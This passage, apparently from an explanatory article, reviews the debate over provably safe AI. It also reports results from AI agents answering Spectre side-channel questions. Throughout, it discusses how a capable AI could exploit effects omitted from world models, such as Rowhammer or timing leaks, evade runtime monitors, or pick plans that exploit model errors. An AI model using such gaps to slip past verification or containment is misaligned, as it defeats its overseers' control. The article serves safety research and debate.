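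They defined 26 questions relevant to Spectre attacks and scored those that had reliable reference answers, which they withheld from the agents. Each question received five attempts:

| Target | Questions scored | Correct attempts | Questions answered correctly at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C910, a commercial processor | 16 | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| gem5, a processor simulator | 20 | 83.0% | 100% |

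Much of the C910's design is public, so the language model might have learned some of the answers in training. It is less likely to have learned the answers for the simulator, because Lyu and colleagues varied the simulator's hidden settings. In both cases, people had already decided which properties to look for.

Designers built all these systems to find or use leaks, so the task rewarded them for using effects the specification omitted. The results are evidence of what solvers can do, but they don't show how often a solver with an unrelated task would exploit a side channel.

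### The dispute over AI safety by proof

Some researchers want to use formal proofs to make advanced AI safe, which raises the problem of omitted effects on a larger scale. The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the world model to check the system against the specification. The verifier might produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

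Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to include hyperproperties, so a specification could require noninterference. They also require the world model to cover all effects relevant to the safety specification, so a model that omitted a safety-relevant side channel would violate their definition. However, it is hard to know that a model omits nothing relevant.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that proof is the only guaranteed way to control an AI system more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. In their plan, powerful hardware would run only programs that come with proofs of safety. They add that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find.

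That last argument works for a completely described machine with finitely many states, since one could in principle check every state. But Rowhammer shows that the reverse doesn't hold for a physical machine, which can violate a property proved about its model. Tegmark and Omohundro's list of unsolved problems includes limiting the error that arises when a formal computation stands in for a physical device, and detecting hidden analogue flaws, such as a backdoor that opens after a rare instruction has charged a concealed capacitor.

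In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of its software, but not the landing itself. He cites an analysis that attributed about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 percent of the risk. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a particular machine matches the one in the proof, with no backdoors or manufacturing defects, and concludes that guaranteeing this would require intensive, continuous physical inspections.

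Defenders reply that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that their approach requires a measurable limit on risk, not a failure rate of zero. Ammann adds that a world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof of safety without predicting the exact temperature.

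This addresses the complaint that models are imprecise, but not the problem of missing variables. A model can allow any temperature below 50 only if it includes temperature. But it doesn't always need to specify how a variable behaves. The seL4 researchers could reason about time without a detailed model of the hardware, but only because they knew that time mattered and could list what it might depend on.

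Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this gives about 90 percent for 100 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. ε must also hold for the plan the solver chooses. An estimate based on ordinary plans might not, because a search for a high score can favour plans that exploit the model's errors.

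Ammann recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a safer backup if the observations depart from the model. This would catch an omitted effect only if the effect disturbed something the monitor measures. A Rowhammer bit flip might do that, but a timing leak might not disturb anything.

In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro's answer is to design systems that people can verify, including hardware that doesn't leak signals to hostile sensors. Another commenter agreed that programmers could prove how their own software behaves, but said they couldn't prove that it will be harmless to everything it interacts with. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the server and its bug.

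The two sides agree more about small, well-understood systems. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. In reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the larger programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposals were recent and funded projects were under way. Ammann doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots and considers it better suited to tasks such as managing electricity grids.

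She also limits it to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This excludes the most extreme solvers, but a solver doesn't need new physics to exploit an omitted effect. Rowhammer and Thompson's circuit both depend on ordinary electronics that a digital model leaves out.

AI is making proofs easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When AI systems had to write the program as well as the proof, they succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected models and specifications to be the greater obstacle. Faster proving doesn't identify the variables a model lacks, although Ammann hopes AI assistants will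 also help people find gaps in their models.

More recent proposals tend to claim less. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for security while accepting that it can't eliminate every risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes chains of verification that start from the hardware among its subjects for research. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves limits on an AI agent's actions without assuming anything about its goals. The proofs cover only actions that pass through a verified interface, and exclude side channels, timing and hardware behaviour. For systems that need high assurance, the paper recommends adding sandboxing and other forms of isolation.
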